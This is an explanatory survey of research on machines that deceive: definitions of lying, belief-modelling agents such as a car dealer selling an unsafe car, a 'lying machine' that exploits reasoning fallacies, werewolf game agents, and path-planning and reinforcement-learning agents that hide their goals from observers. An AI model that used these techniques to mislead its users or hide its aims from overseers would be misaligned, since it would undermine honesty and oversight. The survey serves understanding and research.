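Hypergames have a mixed record as a forecasting tool. Davis reports that days before the air campaign against Iraq in January 1991, two analysts used a hypergame to predict air strikes followed by a ground war, with Iraq responding with Scud missiles and unconventional weapons. He says the predictions matched events well. But Iraq didn't use unconventional weapons, and a United Nations deadline was about to expire, so an attack was easy to foresee. The forecast also tested whether a hypergame can describe existing misunderstandings, which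 is easier than creating a new one.

### Lies that deceive nobody

Whether a listener who knows the sender's strategy can be deceived depends partly on the definition of deception. Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, separates lying from deception. A message is a lie if it has an accepted meaning that the sender believes is false. If the hider is in the left corridor, "I'm on the right" is a lie no matter what the listener concludes from it.

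Deception depends on what the receiver comes to believe. Write *μ*(· | *m*) for her beliefs after message *m*. The message is deceptive if the sender could have sent some other message *n* such that

*μ*(· | *m*) = *p* *μ*(· | *n*) + (1 − *p*)*ρ*

where *p* is less than 1, *ρ* is a belief that gives the truth no chance at all, and *n* would have given it some chance. In other words, *m* leaves her with a diluted version of a better belief that she could have had. With only two possibilities, a message is deceptive if another one would have made the truth look more likely to her.

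A hider who always lies deceives only the seekers who believe him. A seeker who knows that he always lies goes left when he says "right", and learns as much as if he had told the truth. Likewise, inflated letters of recommendation deceive no one if every reader discounts them. If the hider names corridors at random, half of his messages are lies, but they don't deceive seekers who know what he is doing, because the messages don't change their beliefs.

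On Sobel's definition, by contrast, a poker bluff deceives even an opponent who expects it. She knows that a third of bets are bluffs, so her beliefs are right on average. But when the bettor has a losing hand, his bet leaves her thinking there is only a one-in-three chance of that, whereas she would have been certain if he had not bet.

Sobel defines harm separately from lying and deception, calling a message *damaging* if a different one would have led the receiver to a better decision. When the fire's severity is 0.31, the scout robot truthfully says "serious" and the commander sends 0.65. If it had said "minor", she would have sent 0.15, which is closer to what she needed. The report is therefore damaging, but it is not a lie, because it is true, and it is not deceptive, because "minor" would have wrongly convinced her that the severity was below 0.3.

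### Does a rational listener count as deceived?

Other economists define deception more narrowly. Sobel cites Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who say that it requires false beliefs and that such beliefs are "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis". On their view, the poker player made a well-judged gamble and lost, but was not deceived.

Immanuel Kant held that lying would defeat itself if everyone lied whenever it suited them. The philosopher Brian Skyrms replied in his book *Signals* that in some signalling games the sender deceives the receiver every time. Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, objects that the signals in these games leave the receiver knowing less than she could have known but don't mislead her.

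The disagreement is about cases like this one. Food is in one of four fields, two by the river and two on a hill. The sender knows which field it is in but says only "river" or "hill", because the receiver would take most of the food if she knew the exact field. His message raises the probability of one wrong field from a quarter to a half, and he gains from her uncertainty. It also raises the probability of the right field by the same amount and rules out the other two. Fallis's objection seems right here, since the receiver is better informed than before. Under Sobel's definition, the message is deceptive only if the sender could have named the exact field and she would have believed him.

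Mimicry is a harder case for Fallis's side. A male firefly sees a flash that could come from a female of his own species or from a predator imitating her. Once males have adapted to the predators, they can correctly infer from the flash that one or the other is there. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum post, asks whether the predator's flash is still deceptive then, and cites Fallis and Peter Lewis as willing to give up the intuition that it is. But in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis later offered a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead the receiver.

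A theory of deception can also be too broad. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, argues that Skyrms's theory classifies some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive. A sender with a limited vocabulary has to group different situations under one signal, and the grouping that suits both parties best may not be the one that suits the receiver best. A rescue robot with only three warning lights could be classed as deceptive for this reason alone. In *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* (2015), Martínez also describes games in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent without destroying the flow of information.

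Much of this dispute is about what the word "deception" means. Both sides can agree that a receiver who knows the sender's strategy has correct beliefs on average, and that the sender can still benefit from leaving the receiver ignorant in a particular case. A designer choosing a strategy needs to know how large that benefit is more than whether the strategy counts as deception.

### What a designer has to estimate

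The hider's profit depends mostly on *q*. He can estimate it easily by naming corridors at random and counting how often seekers search the one he names. Believers always do, and seekers who know that the messages are random do so half the time. If seekers follow his message 85 percent of the time, *q* is about 0.7, and he should start to lie. If they follow it 70 percent of the time, *q* is about 0.4, and he should carry on as before. This estimate works only if nobody second-guesses him. If believers and second-guessers were equally common, seekers would follow him half the time, just as they would if everybody ignored him.

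The estimate also goes out of date. Crawford points out that players can learn an equilibrium if they repeat the same game often enough. If *q* starts at 0.7 and a fifth of the remaining believers stop believing after each round, it falls to 0.56 and then to about 0.45, so lying is worthwhile only in the first two rounds.

The designer also needs to estimate how much the hider loses when a lie is exposed. Suppose that a seeker who catches the hider after a lie punishes him, and that the punishment is as bad for him as an escape is good. At *q* = 0.7, always lying is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of an escape on average. Silence is worth 0.5, so he should say nothing. Lying would be better than silence only if *q* were above 0.75.

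Davis built these trade-offs into what he calls the *deception design problem*. A program searches for false payoffs to show the mark and scores each set on its benefit to the deceiver, its cost, and the risk if the mark finds out. It keeps the sets that no other set beats on all three counts. Davis tried it on a simulated air battle in which each side had seven options, for 98 payoffs in all. The program found seven efficient deceptions, many of them with no risk by his measure. In some deceptions of this kind, the mark could discover the truth only by choosing an option that looked worse to him. But each of the seven changed at least 94 of the 98 payoffs, and a pilot has few ways to give an opponent that many false impressions during a fight.

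## How do agents reason about what others will believe?

An agent that faces one particular mark can do more than estimate how many listeners are believers. It can represent what she already thinks and work out what she would conclude from each thing it might say or do. If *B* stands for belief and *I* for intention, a deceiver D that tries to make a mark M believe a false statement *p* satisfies two conditions:

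- *B*(D, not-*p*) and *I*(D, *B*(M, *p*)): D believes that *p* is false and intends M to believe it.
- *B*(D, act → *B*(M, *p*)): D expects its act to bring this about.

To meet the second condition, an agent needs a model of its partner that covers beliefs as well as payoffs. Wagner and Arkin's hider used a simple model in which the seeker believed every signal it noticed. Other designs give the target more elaborate rules for deciding what to believe.

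### Hearers who believe what they can't contradict

Logicians treat a lie as an announcement that may change what a hearer believes. *Logical Definitions of Lying* (Sakama, 2011) expresses twelve definitions from the philosophical literature in a logic of belief and intention and compares them. A lie can fail to deceive, so a logic of deception also needs a rule for how the hearer responds.

In *Robotic Misdirection, For Good Causes*, Fowler, Thieme and Licato (2017) describe two rules for how a hearer responds to a statement, taken from work by Sakama and Hans van Ditmarsch. A credulous hearer assumes the speaker is sincere and believes whatever it hears, even if it already believes the opposite. A sceptical hearer accepts a statement only if it is consistent with its existing beliefs.

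Fowler and colleagues apply the sceptical rule to a robot that guards a research laboratory. A would-be thief asks the robot to let him in and claims to be a friend of an employee. The robot has instructions to avoid conflict, so instead of refusing, it tells him it no longer has the key.

To choose a lie, the robot discards any statement that contradicts the thief's beliefs, and then any that wouldn't lead him to do what the robot wants. The lie about the key fails the first check if he has just watched the robot unlock the door, and the second if he would wait for someone else with a key. Fowler and colleagues define strategic deception as deception that achieves the deceiver's goal, so they would count the second case as a failure even if he believed the robot completely.

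Sceptics of this kind are still easy to fool. A thief with no opinion about the key would accept that a goat had eaten it as readily as he would accept that the robot had lost it. The two checks also don't rank the lies that pass them.

### A dealer and an unsafe car

*Deception* (Sarkadi, 2018) outlines a scheme in which the deceiver relies on its target to make an inference. The deceiver wants her to believe *q*. It believes that *p* is false and that she accepts "if *p*, then *q*", so it tells her *p* and leaves her to infer *q*.

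Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, turned this scheme into a belief-desire-intention agent, a program that stores beliefs and goals and commits to actions based on them. In their main example, the deceiver is Donald, a car dealer who wants to sell an unsafe BMW. Ivan, the buyer, doesn't know whether the car is safe. Both believe a safe car is worth buying.

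The model draws on two theories of how people deceive. In Information Manipulation Theory 2, a speaker selects a few pieces of information to convey a whole meaning, and the listener reconstructs the whole from those pieces. In Interpersonal Deception Theory, deceivers are limited by how much the listener trusts them, how skilled they are at communicating, and how much information they have to handle at once.

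The theories disagree about mental effort. According to the first, lying takes no more effort than telling the truth, while according to the second, greater effort makes liars more likely to give themselves away (Sarkadi, 2024, *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*). The car dealer's program doesn't model mental effort, which Sarkadi and colleagues left for later work.

Three numbers between 0 and 1 represent the other factors. α is Ivan's trust in Donald, β is Donald's skill at reading that trust, and γ is Donald's confidence in his partner model. In the example all three are 0.8, and the exchange goes as follows:

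1. Ivan asks whether the BMW is safe.
2. Donald imagines answering "no" and adds this to his model of Ivan's beliefs. Nothing in the model would then lead Ivan to buy the car.
3. Donald imagines answering "yes". Ivan believes that safe cars are worth buying, so he would conclude that he should buy this one, which is what Donald wants.
4. Donald estimates the chance that the lie will work as α × β × γ = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.
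5. He compares this with a threshold. A reckless deceiver lies if the estimate is at least 0.25, and a cautious one only if it is at least 0.75. Donald is reckless, so he says that the car is safe.
6. Ivan compares his trust with a threshold of his own, which is 0.25 for a credulous buyer and 0.75 for a sceptical one. He is sceptical, but his trust is 0.8, so he believes Donald and concludes that he should buy the car.

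Psychologists have long debated whether people understand other minds by holding a theory about them or by simulating them. Donald does both. His rule about what Ivan thinks of safe cars is a small theory, and he uses it to run a simulation each time he imagines an answer.

### An honest answer that misleads

If Ivan doesn't trust Donald enough, he believes the opposite of what Donald says. Sarkadi and colleagues work through an abstract case in which a cautious deceiver meets a sceptical listener, whose trust in him is only 0.4. If we apply this case to the car, Donald estimates his chance of success at 0.26, decides that lying is too risky, and admits that the BMW is unsafe. Ivan thinks this is a lie, concludes that the car is safe, and buys it.

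The table applies the model's rules to three levels of trust, with skill and confidence both at 0.8.

| Buyer's trust | Estimated success of a lie | Cautious dealer, sceptical buyer | Cautious dealer, credulous buyer | Reckless dealer, sceptical buyer | Reckless dealer, credulous buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.13 | Truth; buys | Truth; buys | Truth; buys | Truth; buys |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | Truth; buys | Truth; doesn't buy | Lie; doesn't buy | Lie; buys |
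| 0.8 | 0.51 | Truth; doesn't buy | Truth; doesn't buy | Lie; buys | Lie; buys |

A sceptical buyer with a trust of 0.4 ends up with the unsafe car if the dealer is honest and avoids it if the dealer lies. Sarkadi and colleagues call the first outcome "unintended deception" and consider it their most significant result, because it suggests that scepticism can harm the sceptic. But they define deception as intentional, so this outcome doesn't meet their own definition.

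The result also depends on the program's strange handling of doubt. A sceptical buyer with a trust of 0.7 thinks the dealer's answer is probably true, yet believes the opposite. The program doesn't let him stay undecided. If he could disregard an answer he didn't trust, he still wouldn't know whether the car was safe, so he would have no reason to buy it.

The formula for Donald's estimate also misrepresents a dealer who reads people badly. He should sometimes overestimate how much they trust him, but in the formula, poor skill can only lower his estimate. With skill and confidence both at 0.8, the estimate can't exceed 0.64, so a cautious dealer would be honest even with a buyer who trusted him completely.

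Sarkadi and colleagues implemented the model in Jason, a programming language for agents, and worked out the outcome for each combination of attitudes and probability ranges. They gave no method for measuring trust, skill or confidence and didn't test the model with people. The outcomes therefore follow from the rules they chose, and real buyers may respond differently.

### Choosing which lie to tell

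In Sarkadi and colleagues' model, Ivan either believes a statement or believes its opposite. De Rosis, Carofiglio and colleagues had already built a simulator, Mouth of Truth, in which belief comes in degrees (*Can Computers Deliberately Deceive?*, 2003). They applied it to a simplified version of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a hidden player tries to make a questioner misjudge who is answering.

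Like Wagner and Arkin's hider, the simulator uses a network of linked probabilities, so a deceiver can try to change a belief by lying about something else. *The Great Deceivers* (Dias, Aylett and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a sender who wants to cast doubt on whether it rained and says that the ground outside is dry.

A small calculation shows why leading the mark to believe that the ground is dry can be better than directly denying that it rained. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it rained, and that the ground would be dry 10 percent of the time after rain and 80 percent of the time without it. If she believes that the ground is dry, her estimate of the chance that it rained falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11 percent. If she believed a direct denial, it would fall to zero.

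But she may be more suspicious of the denial, because she can see what the deceiver wants her to think. Suppose she would believe the denial 30 percent of the time and the remark about the ground 80 percent of the time, and would otherwise ignore what she heard. Her estimate would then average 35 percent after the denial and 19 percent after the remark, so the deceiver should talk about the ground.

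De Rosis and colleagues discuss several criteria a receiver might use to decide whether to believe a message, including how plausible its content is and how informative its source is. They ran an evaluation study, which supported their method but led them to revise part of it.

Dias and colleagues point out that the sender acts as if the receiver shared its beliefs and rules of reasoning. The sender would therefore misjudge a receiver who knew that someone had just hosed down the ground, or who was standing at a window.

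### The lying machine

A deceiver can also exploit reasoning mistakes that most people make. The lying machine, a program Micah Clark described in his 2010 doctoral thesis, does this by constructing arguments. It stores its beliefs about the world separately from its beliefs about what its audience believes (Clark and Bringsjord, 2024, *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents*). It then compares what it believes, what the audience ought to conclude, and what the audience will probably conclude.

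One of the mistakes it can use comes from a puzzle about a hand of cards. Exactly one of these two statements is true:

- If there is a king in the hand, there is an ace.
- If there isn't a king in the hand, there is an ace.

The hand can't contain an ace, although nearly everyone concludes that it does. One of the statements has to be false, and in standard logic an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So whichever statement is false, there is no ace.

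The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models can explain this mistake. People picture the ways the statements could be true and overlook that one of them has to be false. The lying machine uses the theory to predict which inferences people will accept, whether or not they are valid.

The program builds an argument by starting from premises it predicts the audience already accepts and searching for chains of inferences that lead to the intended conclusion. It scores each inference by how hard it would be for a person to follow, then picks the chain that scores as easiest, on the assumption that people find easy arguments more credible. The program argues for both true and false conclusions, so it sometimes uses a fallacy to persuade people of something true. In *Mendacity and deception* (2011), Clark describes the program's method as an abuse of common ground, the shared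 understanding of context and conventions that people rely on when they communicate.

Clark tested these arguments on people in two experiments, both of which used two kinds of short reasoning problems. Logic and the theory of mental models gave the same answers to the control problems but different answers to the experimental problems, so people who reasoned as the theory predicts would get the experimental problems wrong.

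In one experiment, group A solved the problems without help. Groups B and C acted as graders and judged arguments for an answer. Group B saw handwritten arguments that violated both logic and the theory. Group C saw the machine's arguments, which were valid for the control problems and fallacious for the experimental ones.

Clark measured how much less accurate people were on the experimental problems than on the control problems. The average gap was 22.2 percentage points in group A, 32.1 in group B and 68.3 in group C. The gap in group C was significantly larger than in either of the other groups, so the machine's arguments made an already common error much more frequent.

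In the other experiment, each participant saw two opposing arguments for every problem and judged which was correct. The gap was 54.8 points, even though one argument for each experimental problem was valid and led to the right answer. People were about as confident on the experimental problems as on the control problems, which suggests they didn't notice anything wrong.

This second result has more than one possible explanation. The machine wrote the correct argument for every control problem and the incorrect one for every experimental problem, and the opposing arguments were all handwritten. A preference for the machine's wording would have produced the same gap. The valid arguments for the experimental problems also went against the theory of mental models, so people probably found them hard to follow. A rebuttal that explained the mistake in plain terms might have worked better.

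Still, the experiments provide evidence that a program's model of how people reason can help it mislead them, which the car dealer example does not. But Clark tested the illusions mainly with innocuous material such as playing cards. People might check an argument more carefully if it concerned their own money or health.

### What the mark thinks the deceiver thinks

Donald's simulation assumes that Ivan will believe whatever he hears. If Donald also modelled what Ivan thinks of him, he could deceive a distrustful buyer by telling a truth that the buyer would take for a lie. Kongming did this with his campfires. Sarkadi mentioned this form of deception in 2018, but the dealer in the 2019 model can't plan it. A dealer who knew each buyer's trust and threshold could sell the car every time by lying to the buyers who would believe him and telling the truth to the rest.

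Researchers describe the ability to reason about others' beliefs, called theory of mind, by counting levels. An agent with one level represents what others believe. An agent with two levels also represents what they believe about other agents' beliefs, including its own.

How deeply a listener reasons matters too. Suppose half of all used cars are safe. An inspection certificate comes with 80 percent of the safe cars and 10 percent of the unsafe ones, and new tyres come with 60 percent of the safe cars and 50 percent of the unsafe ones. An honest dealer shows the certificate if he has one. Otherwise, he mentions the tyres if they are new.

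A buyer who takes the remark about tyres at face value will raise her estimate that the car is safe from 50 percent to about 55 percent. If she asks why the seller chose that remark, she will realise that he has no certificate and instead lower her estimate to about 21 percent. Weak evidence for a claim can make people doubt it, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) attributes the effect to listeners allowing for a speaker's hidden agenda.

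A dealer who foresaw the buyer's reasoning couldn't avoid it by keeping quiet. An honest dealer says nothing only when the car has neither a certificate nor new tyres, so the buyer's estimate should then be about 15 percent. A forged certificate would raise it to 89 percent if she didn't suspect forgery. Understanding how a sceptical buyer reasons could therefore give a dealer a stronger motive to lie.

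Each extra level of reasoning makes the calculation much larger. In Dias and colleagues' design, an agent keeps a model of every other agent, and each of those models contains further models. In a group of three, an agent needs 6 models for two levels, 14 for three and 30 for four. In a group of five, it needs 20 for two levels and 84 for three. Equilibrium analysis avoids this growth, but it doesn't describe a target who stops reasoning after one or two levels.

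Dias and colleagues tested the value of a second level in a version of the party game Werewolf. One of five players is secretly the werewolf, and the other four are its potential victims. In each round every player accuses another, and the player they settle on leaves the game and reveals its identity. The werewolf wins if it survives until only one victim remains.

The one-level werewolf tried to eliminate players who suspected it and to direct suspicion at players whom nobody had accused. The two-level werewolf avoided drawing attention to itself. It accused players whom others already suspected, so that the victims would think it shared their suspicions. The victims had only a one-level theory of mind in both versions.

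Dias and colleagues ran each version ten times. The one-level werewolf never won, while the two-level werewolf won twice and lasted 0.6 rounds longer on average. The difference in wins is weak evidence, because if the versions were equally good, both wins would go to the two-level werewolf about one time in four. The werewolves also followed different strategies, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of depth of reasoning. A program could accuse whoever had already received the most accusations without representing anyone's beliefs.

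Dias and colleagues also showed each of 60 people a video of one of the two versions. Viewers rated the two-level werewolf as significantly more intelligent and better at deceiving the other players. But each video showed that version's best game, and the one-level werewolf had lost all of its games, so viewers may have rated the two-level werewolf higher because they saw it win.

### When the partner model is wrong

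All of these deceivers start with much of the information they need about their targets. The robot guard has a list of the thief's relevant beliefs, and Donald knows the rule Ivan will use. *Lie to Me* (Dias, Reis and Paiva, 2013) reports that both werewolves knew the rules the victims used to decide whom to suspect. The lying machine needs to know less about each person because it relies on errors that people commonly make, but it still has to guess which premises its audience will accept.

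A false partner model can make a lie useless. If Ivan wants the BMW for spare parts, he won't care whether it is safe. The number γ is supposed to allow for such mistakes, but Donald's confidence may also be wrong. Suppose he is 80 percent confident that buyers care about safety, but only 30 percent of them do. With a trust of 0.8, he estimates his chance of success at 0.51. If trust and concern for safety are unrelated, the lie will actually work on 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 percent of buyers, which is just below the threshold at which even a reckless deceiver would lie.

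A mark may also know something the deceiver has overlooked. Donald's program assumes that Ivan starts with no belief about whether the car is safe. If Ivan has already read an inspection report, the lie will contradict what he knows, and he may stop trusting Donald about everything else.

People too can misjudge what their listeners will believe. In three experiments, *Why Don't People Lie More?* found that message senders often overestimated how believable the truth was compared with a lie. A program that used the same estimates would sometimes tell the truth when a lie would have served it better.

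Most of these models end when the target reaches a conclusion, so they leave out the consequences of a failed lie. *Recognizing Deception* (Bridewell and Isaac, 2011) describes a framework for attributing beliefs to others and shows how a system using it could respond after detecting a lie. Sarkadi has since argued for simulating whole societies of people and machines, partly because deceptive agents could pollute the information everyone shares.

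*Manipulative communication in humans and machines*, from the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics, describes a simulation in which agents try to convince one another that they are credible and may lie about themselves, their friends and their enemies. An agent that receives a message looks for signs of lying and checks how plausible the claim is, given what it already knows. If the message seems credible, the agent adds it to its own knowledge. Otherwise, it tends to ignore the message and record it as an attempt to deceive. This penalises a liar who misjudges what others know, but it could also penalise an honest agent with surprising news.

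## How do agents plan deception over many steps?

A car dealer can deceive a buyer with one sentence, but a moving agent gives an observer new evidence with every step. Suppose a convoy is driving an important guest to one of several destinations, and an observer wants to send an assassin to the right one. Masters and Sardina's *Deceptive Path-Planning* uses an example like this to introduce the problem of finding a route that hides the destination for as long as possible. The observer is doing *goal recognition*, which means inferring an agent's goal from its actions.

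### The observer's rule

The observer assumes that the convoy takes the cheapest route to its destination, or something close to it. The more its movements so far would be a detour on the way to a place, the less likely it is to be going there. For each possible destination *g*, she compares the convoy's current location *n* with its start *s*:

cost difference = (cheapest cost from *n* to *g*) − (cheapest cost from *s* to *g*)

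The lower the difference, the likelier the destination. The rest of the route doesn't matter.

Suppose the streets form a grid and the convoy is going to a hotel, but as far as the observer knows, it could be going to an embassy six blocks west of the hotel on the same street. The convoy starts six blocks south of the point halfway between them, so each is nine blocks away. If it drives one block east, the hotel is eight blocks away and the embassy ten. The cost differences are −1 and +1, so the observer favours the hotel. If it instead drives one block north, both are eight blocks away, and she learns nothing about which one it is going to.

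Masters and Sardina take their two aims, hiding the truth and showing something false, from Bell and Whaley's theory of deception. A convoy hides its destination while some other place looks at least as likely to an observer, and it shows a false destination while another place looks likelier. Masters and Sardina call a step truthful only if the real destination looks likelier than every other place, so a tie counts as deceptive.

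### The last deceptive point

The convoy must eventually give itself away, because the observer will see where it stops. Masters and Sardina call the last place on a route where the real destination isn't yet the likeliest the *last deceptive point*. They also worked out how close to the destination it can be. On the cheapest route from the real destination to a false one, the two cost differences become equal at a distance of

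β = (*c* + *a* − *b*) / 2

where *c* is the cost of travelling between the two destinations, *a* is the cost from the start to the real one and *b* is the cost from the start to the false one. If there are several false destinations, the smallest β applies. For the convoy, β is (6 + 9 − 9) / 2 = 3, so no route can deceive the observer once the hotel is less than three blocks away.

| Route to the hotel | Length in blocks | Last deceptive point | What the observer thinks before then |
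|---|---|---|---|
| East three, then north six | 9 | The start | – |
| North six, then east three | 9 | 3 blocks from the hotel | Either is equally likely |
| West three, north six to the embassy, then east six | 15 | 3 blocks from the hotel | The embassy is likelier |

The second route is as short as the first and hides the destination for six blocks. The third misleads the observer more strongly but is six blocks longer. Her rule makes her keep favouring the embassy for a while after the convoy has driven past it, though Masters and Sardina point out that a person would realise at once that the convoy wasn't stopping there.

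The formula can also give odd results. If the convoy started two blocks further east, the hotel would be seven blocks away and the embassy eleven, and β would fall to 1. The convoy could then get within one block of the hotel before giving itself away. This happens because the formula assumes an observer who considers all destinations equally likely at the start and looks only at changes in distance. A real observer might well expect the convoy to go to the hotel because it is nearer.

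Masters and Sardina tested four strategies on 50 problems from video game maps. The shortest routes had an average length of 215.9, and 40 percent of them were still deceptive halfway to the zone where deception becomes impossible. Routes that went to a false destination first were deceptive all the way to that zone, but their average length was 375.2. The best strategy, which removed every truthful location from the search, also produced routes that were deceptive all the way, and their average length was 248.7, 15 percent more than the shortest routes.

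### How people would do it

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) began *Deceptive robot motion* by asking people how a robot should deceive. Six volunteers and a professional animator drew paths for a disc that had to reach one of two targets without giving away which. In 67 percent of cases the volunteers exaggerated the movement towards the false target, and many hovered around it before moving on. In 14 percent they alternated between the targets, in 7 percent they went directly to the false target first, and in about 5 percent they kept the path ambiguous.

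The researchers then wrote a model that lets a robot plan such movements itself. If all targets are equally likely at the start, the observer in the model gives each target a probability proportional to e^(−cost difference). For example, if one block counts as one unit of cost, the observer gives the hotel a probability of 88 percent after the convoy drives one block east. The robot starts with the direct path and bends it a little at a time to lower the probability the observer gives the real target over the whole movement. With two targets, this produces exaggeration. If the robot instead keeps the two probabilities as close as possible, the path is ambiguous.

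Dragan and colleagues tested the model online with 234 people. Each person watched one clip of the moving disc, cut off at an early, middle or late point, and guessed which target it was going to. The paths made by the model, the animator and a volunteer all misled people significantly more than a straight line did. But by the late point, 65 percent of those watching the model's path guessed correctly. The volunteer's hovering path misled people for longer.

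In another study, with 313 people, exaggeration misled viewers the most, followed by ambiguity and then switching. A surprising number of viewers of the ambiguous path were very confident about which target the disc was heading for, although it was moving straight between the two possible targets.

The model also worked on a robot arm reaching for one of two bottles, in a study with 120 people. When the arm finally turned towards its real target, some viewers said it was only trying to get the right angle for the other bottle.

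Twelve people then played a game in which they had to work out which bottle the robot would take and grab it first. The robot reached directly in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Afterwards, people rated it higher as an adversary but trusted it less. Only seven thought it had deceived them on purpose, while three blamed the mechanics of the arm and two thought a programmer had scripted the movement. There was no comparison group for whom the robot also reached directly in the third round, so some of the change in ratings might have come from losing rather than from the deception.

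### Deceiving the same person again

An opponent who has seen the robot exaggerate once can choose the other target next time. Dragan and colleagues tested this with 51 people. Each person watched six movements, guessed the target halfway through each one, and then saw where the disc went. One group always saw exaggerated paths and another always saw ambiguous ones.

A third group saw a mixture based on a game in which the robot either lies or indicates its real target, and the person either believes it or doesn't. In equilibrium, the robot lies half the time, so its movements reveal nothing about its target, as with the hider who shouts the name of a corridor. The researchers had the robot lie in the first round, when nobody expected deception, and mix lies with honest movements after that.

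Exaggeration deceived everyone in the first round, while the ambiguous path deceived about 40 percent. By the sixth round, the ambiguous path was deceiving significantly more people than exaggeration. The mixture led to the most wrong guesses overall, but this may partly reflect its sequence of four lies and two honest movements. Someone who always believed the disc would have been wrong four times in six, compared with three times on average for someone who guessed at random.

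### Deceptiveness and the deceiver's real goal

The convoy's route past the embassy gets the highest score for showing a false destination. But if the observer believes the convoy is going to the embassy and sends the assassin there, the convoy will drive the guest past him.

In *Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems*, Benke, Papasimeon and Miller (2021) criticise planners that treat deception as the goal and measure success by how badly the observer guesses. They see the same weakness in Wagner and Arkin's algorithm, which chooses a false signal for a single action. By contrast, military deceptions such as the Trojan Horse are coherent plans that serve a goal beyond the deception itself.

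Benke and colleagues propose building deception into the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of how fighter pilots make decisions. After observing the situation, the agent goes through three steps to orient itself:

1. It imagines that its opponent is cooperative, and finds what he could do that would let it reach its goal.
2. It works out what he would have to believe in order to do that.
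3. It looks for biases or gaps in his knowledge that it could use to create that belief.

The agent then makes a plan, acts, and plans again if events differ too much from what it expected. In the convoy example, the plan must keep the assassin away from the hotel when the guest arrives, which might require him to believe that the guest is going to the embassy. If his lookout can't see into the cars, an empty convoy could drive to the embassy while the guest takes a taxi to the hotel. A planner that only compares routes for the convoy would not find this plan.

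Benke and colleagues argue that such an agent doesn't need a separate test of whether deception is worthwhile, because it will choose an honest plan if one achieves the goal without the drawbacks of deception. But they wrote a position paper and didn't build the planner. They also left open how an agent would discover its opponent's biases and gaps in knowledge.

Two newer models measure deception by its results, though neither includes Benke and colleagues' search for exploitable beliefs. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker travelling to one of two goals while a defender, who expects deception, repeatedly assigns resources to one goal or the other. The attacker wants as few resources as possible at its real goal.

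In the convoy example, the observer can send one gunman to the hotel or the embassy for each block the convoy drives, and can't move him later. If she thinks the hotel is the likelier destination, then in equilibrium she sends a gunman there for each block that brings the convoy closer to it than ever before, and to the embassy for every other block. If the convoy drives six blocks north, she sends six gunmen to the hotel. If it then turns east to the hotel, it will face nine gunmen there, as many as if she had known its destination from the start. But if it turns west to the embassy, it will face only three. Deception therefore helps only a convoy with the less expected destination. In general, the equilibrium can require the attacker to mix direct and indirect routes, so that an indirect route doesn't reveal the less expected goal.

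In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026) make the defender the deceiver, rather than the attacker. The defender knows which asset is real and can divert resources to decoys to mislead a moving attacker. They object to "deception for the sake of deception", and their defender uses decoys only when this improves its own result. The method handles more than two possible targets, but it assumes that the attacker knows everything the defender knows about the game except which asset is real.

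### Learning to conceal a goal

In reinforcement learning, the reward function defines what an agent is trying to achieve. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, designed agents to conceal it, which is different from an agent picking up deception during training. The agent first learns how valuable each action would be under its real reward function and under several false ones. It then uses one of two methods:

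- The *ambiguity model* considers only actions that make progress towards the real goal, and picks the one that leaves an observer most uncertain. It ignores false goals once they stop being plausible.
- The *irrationality model* gives extra credit for behaviour that makes little sense under any of the reward functions.

Liu and colleagues measured how much more likely a simulated observer rated the most likely false goal than the real one. The difference averaged −0.24 for an honest agent, −0.16 for the ambiguity model, and −0.13 and −0.009 for two settings of the irrationality model. The deceptive agents therefore made the real goal less obvious, but on average it still looked more likely than any false one. The more irrational agent sometimes took a path over four times as long as the honest agent's.

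The study also tested 69 people, after warning them that the agent might hide its destination. After seeing a quarter of the path, people guessed the destination little better than chance. Early on, they also tended to think that an honest agent was heading for a false goal, presumably because they expected a trick.

Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, found that the ambiguity model works poorly when an agent must learn by trial and error without a model of its surroundings, because the agent explores the wrong places. In their version, the agent behaves deceptively while it learns, so it explores the places a deceptive path would use. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, by Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, extends deceptive planning to problems that don't involve movement.

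An observer who watches an agent over many runs can try to work out its reward function, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to mislead such an observer: lead her to some false conclusion, lead her to a particular one, or make a false explanation look as good as the true one. In simulations of network defence, all three worked while the agents kept at least 98 percent of the reward they could have earned honestly.

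### When the planner is wrong about the observer

Liu and colleagues warn that a plan based on a model of the observer is optimal only if the model matches the real observer, which they consider unlikely. Suppose a river runs just west of the convoy's street, and the observer knows every bridge is closed except the southernmost one, next to the convoy's starting point. The convoy's planner thinks all the bridges are open, so it chooses the route that goes north first. But because of the closures, each block north takes the convoy further from the embassy. After one block, the cost differences are −1 for the hotel and +1 for the embassy, and by Dragan and colleagues' formula the observer is already 88 percent sure the convoy is going to the hotel.

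A deceiver can also benefit from an observer's mistakes. *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (2025) describes a player who departs from the behaviour an inattentive opponent expects. The opponent doesn't notice, so keeps acting on false beliefs.

Observers can also learn from experience. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, simulated 400 trips across grids with five possible goals. A neural network observed roughly half of each route, guessed the goal, and was then updated with the correct answer. The ambiguity model did well at first, but it kept using much the same path, and the observer learned to recognise it. An agent that adjusted its route after every trip also failed to keep up with the observer, because each adjustment responded to what the observer had already learned.

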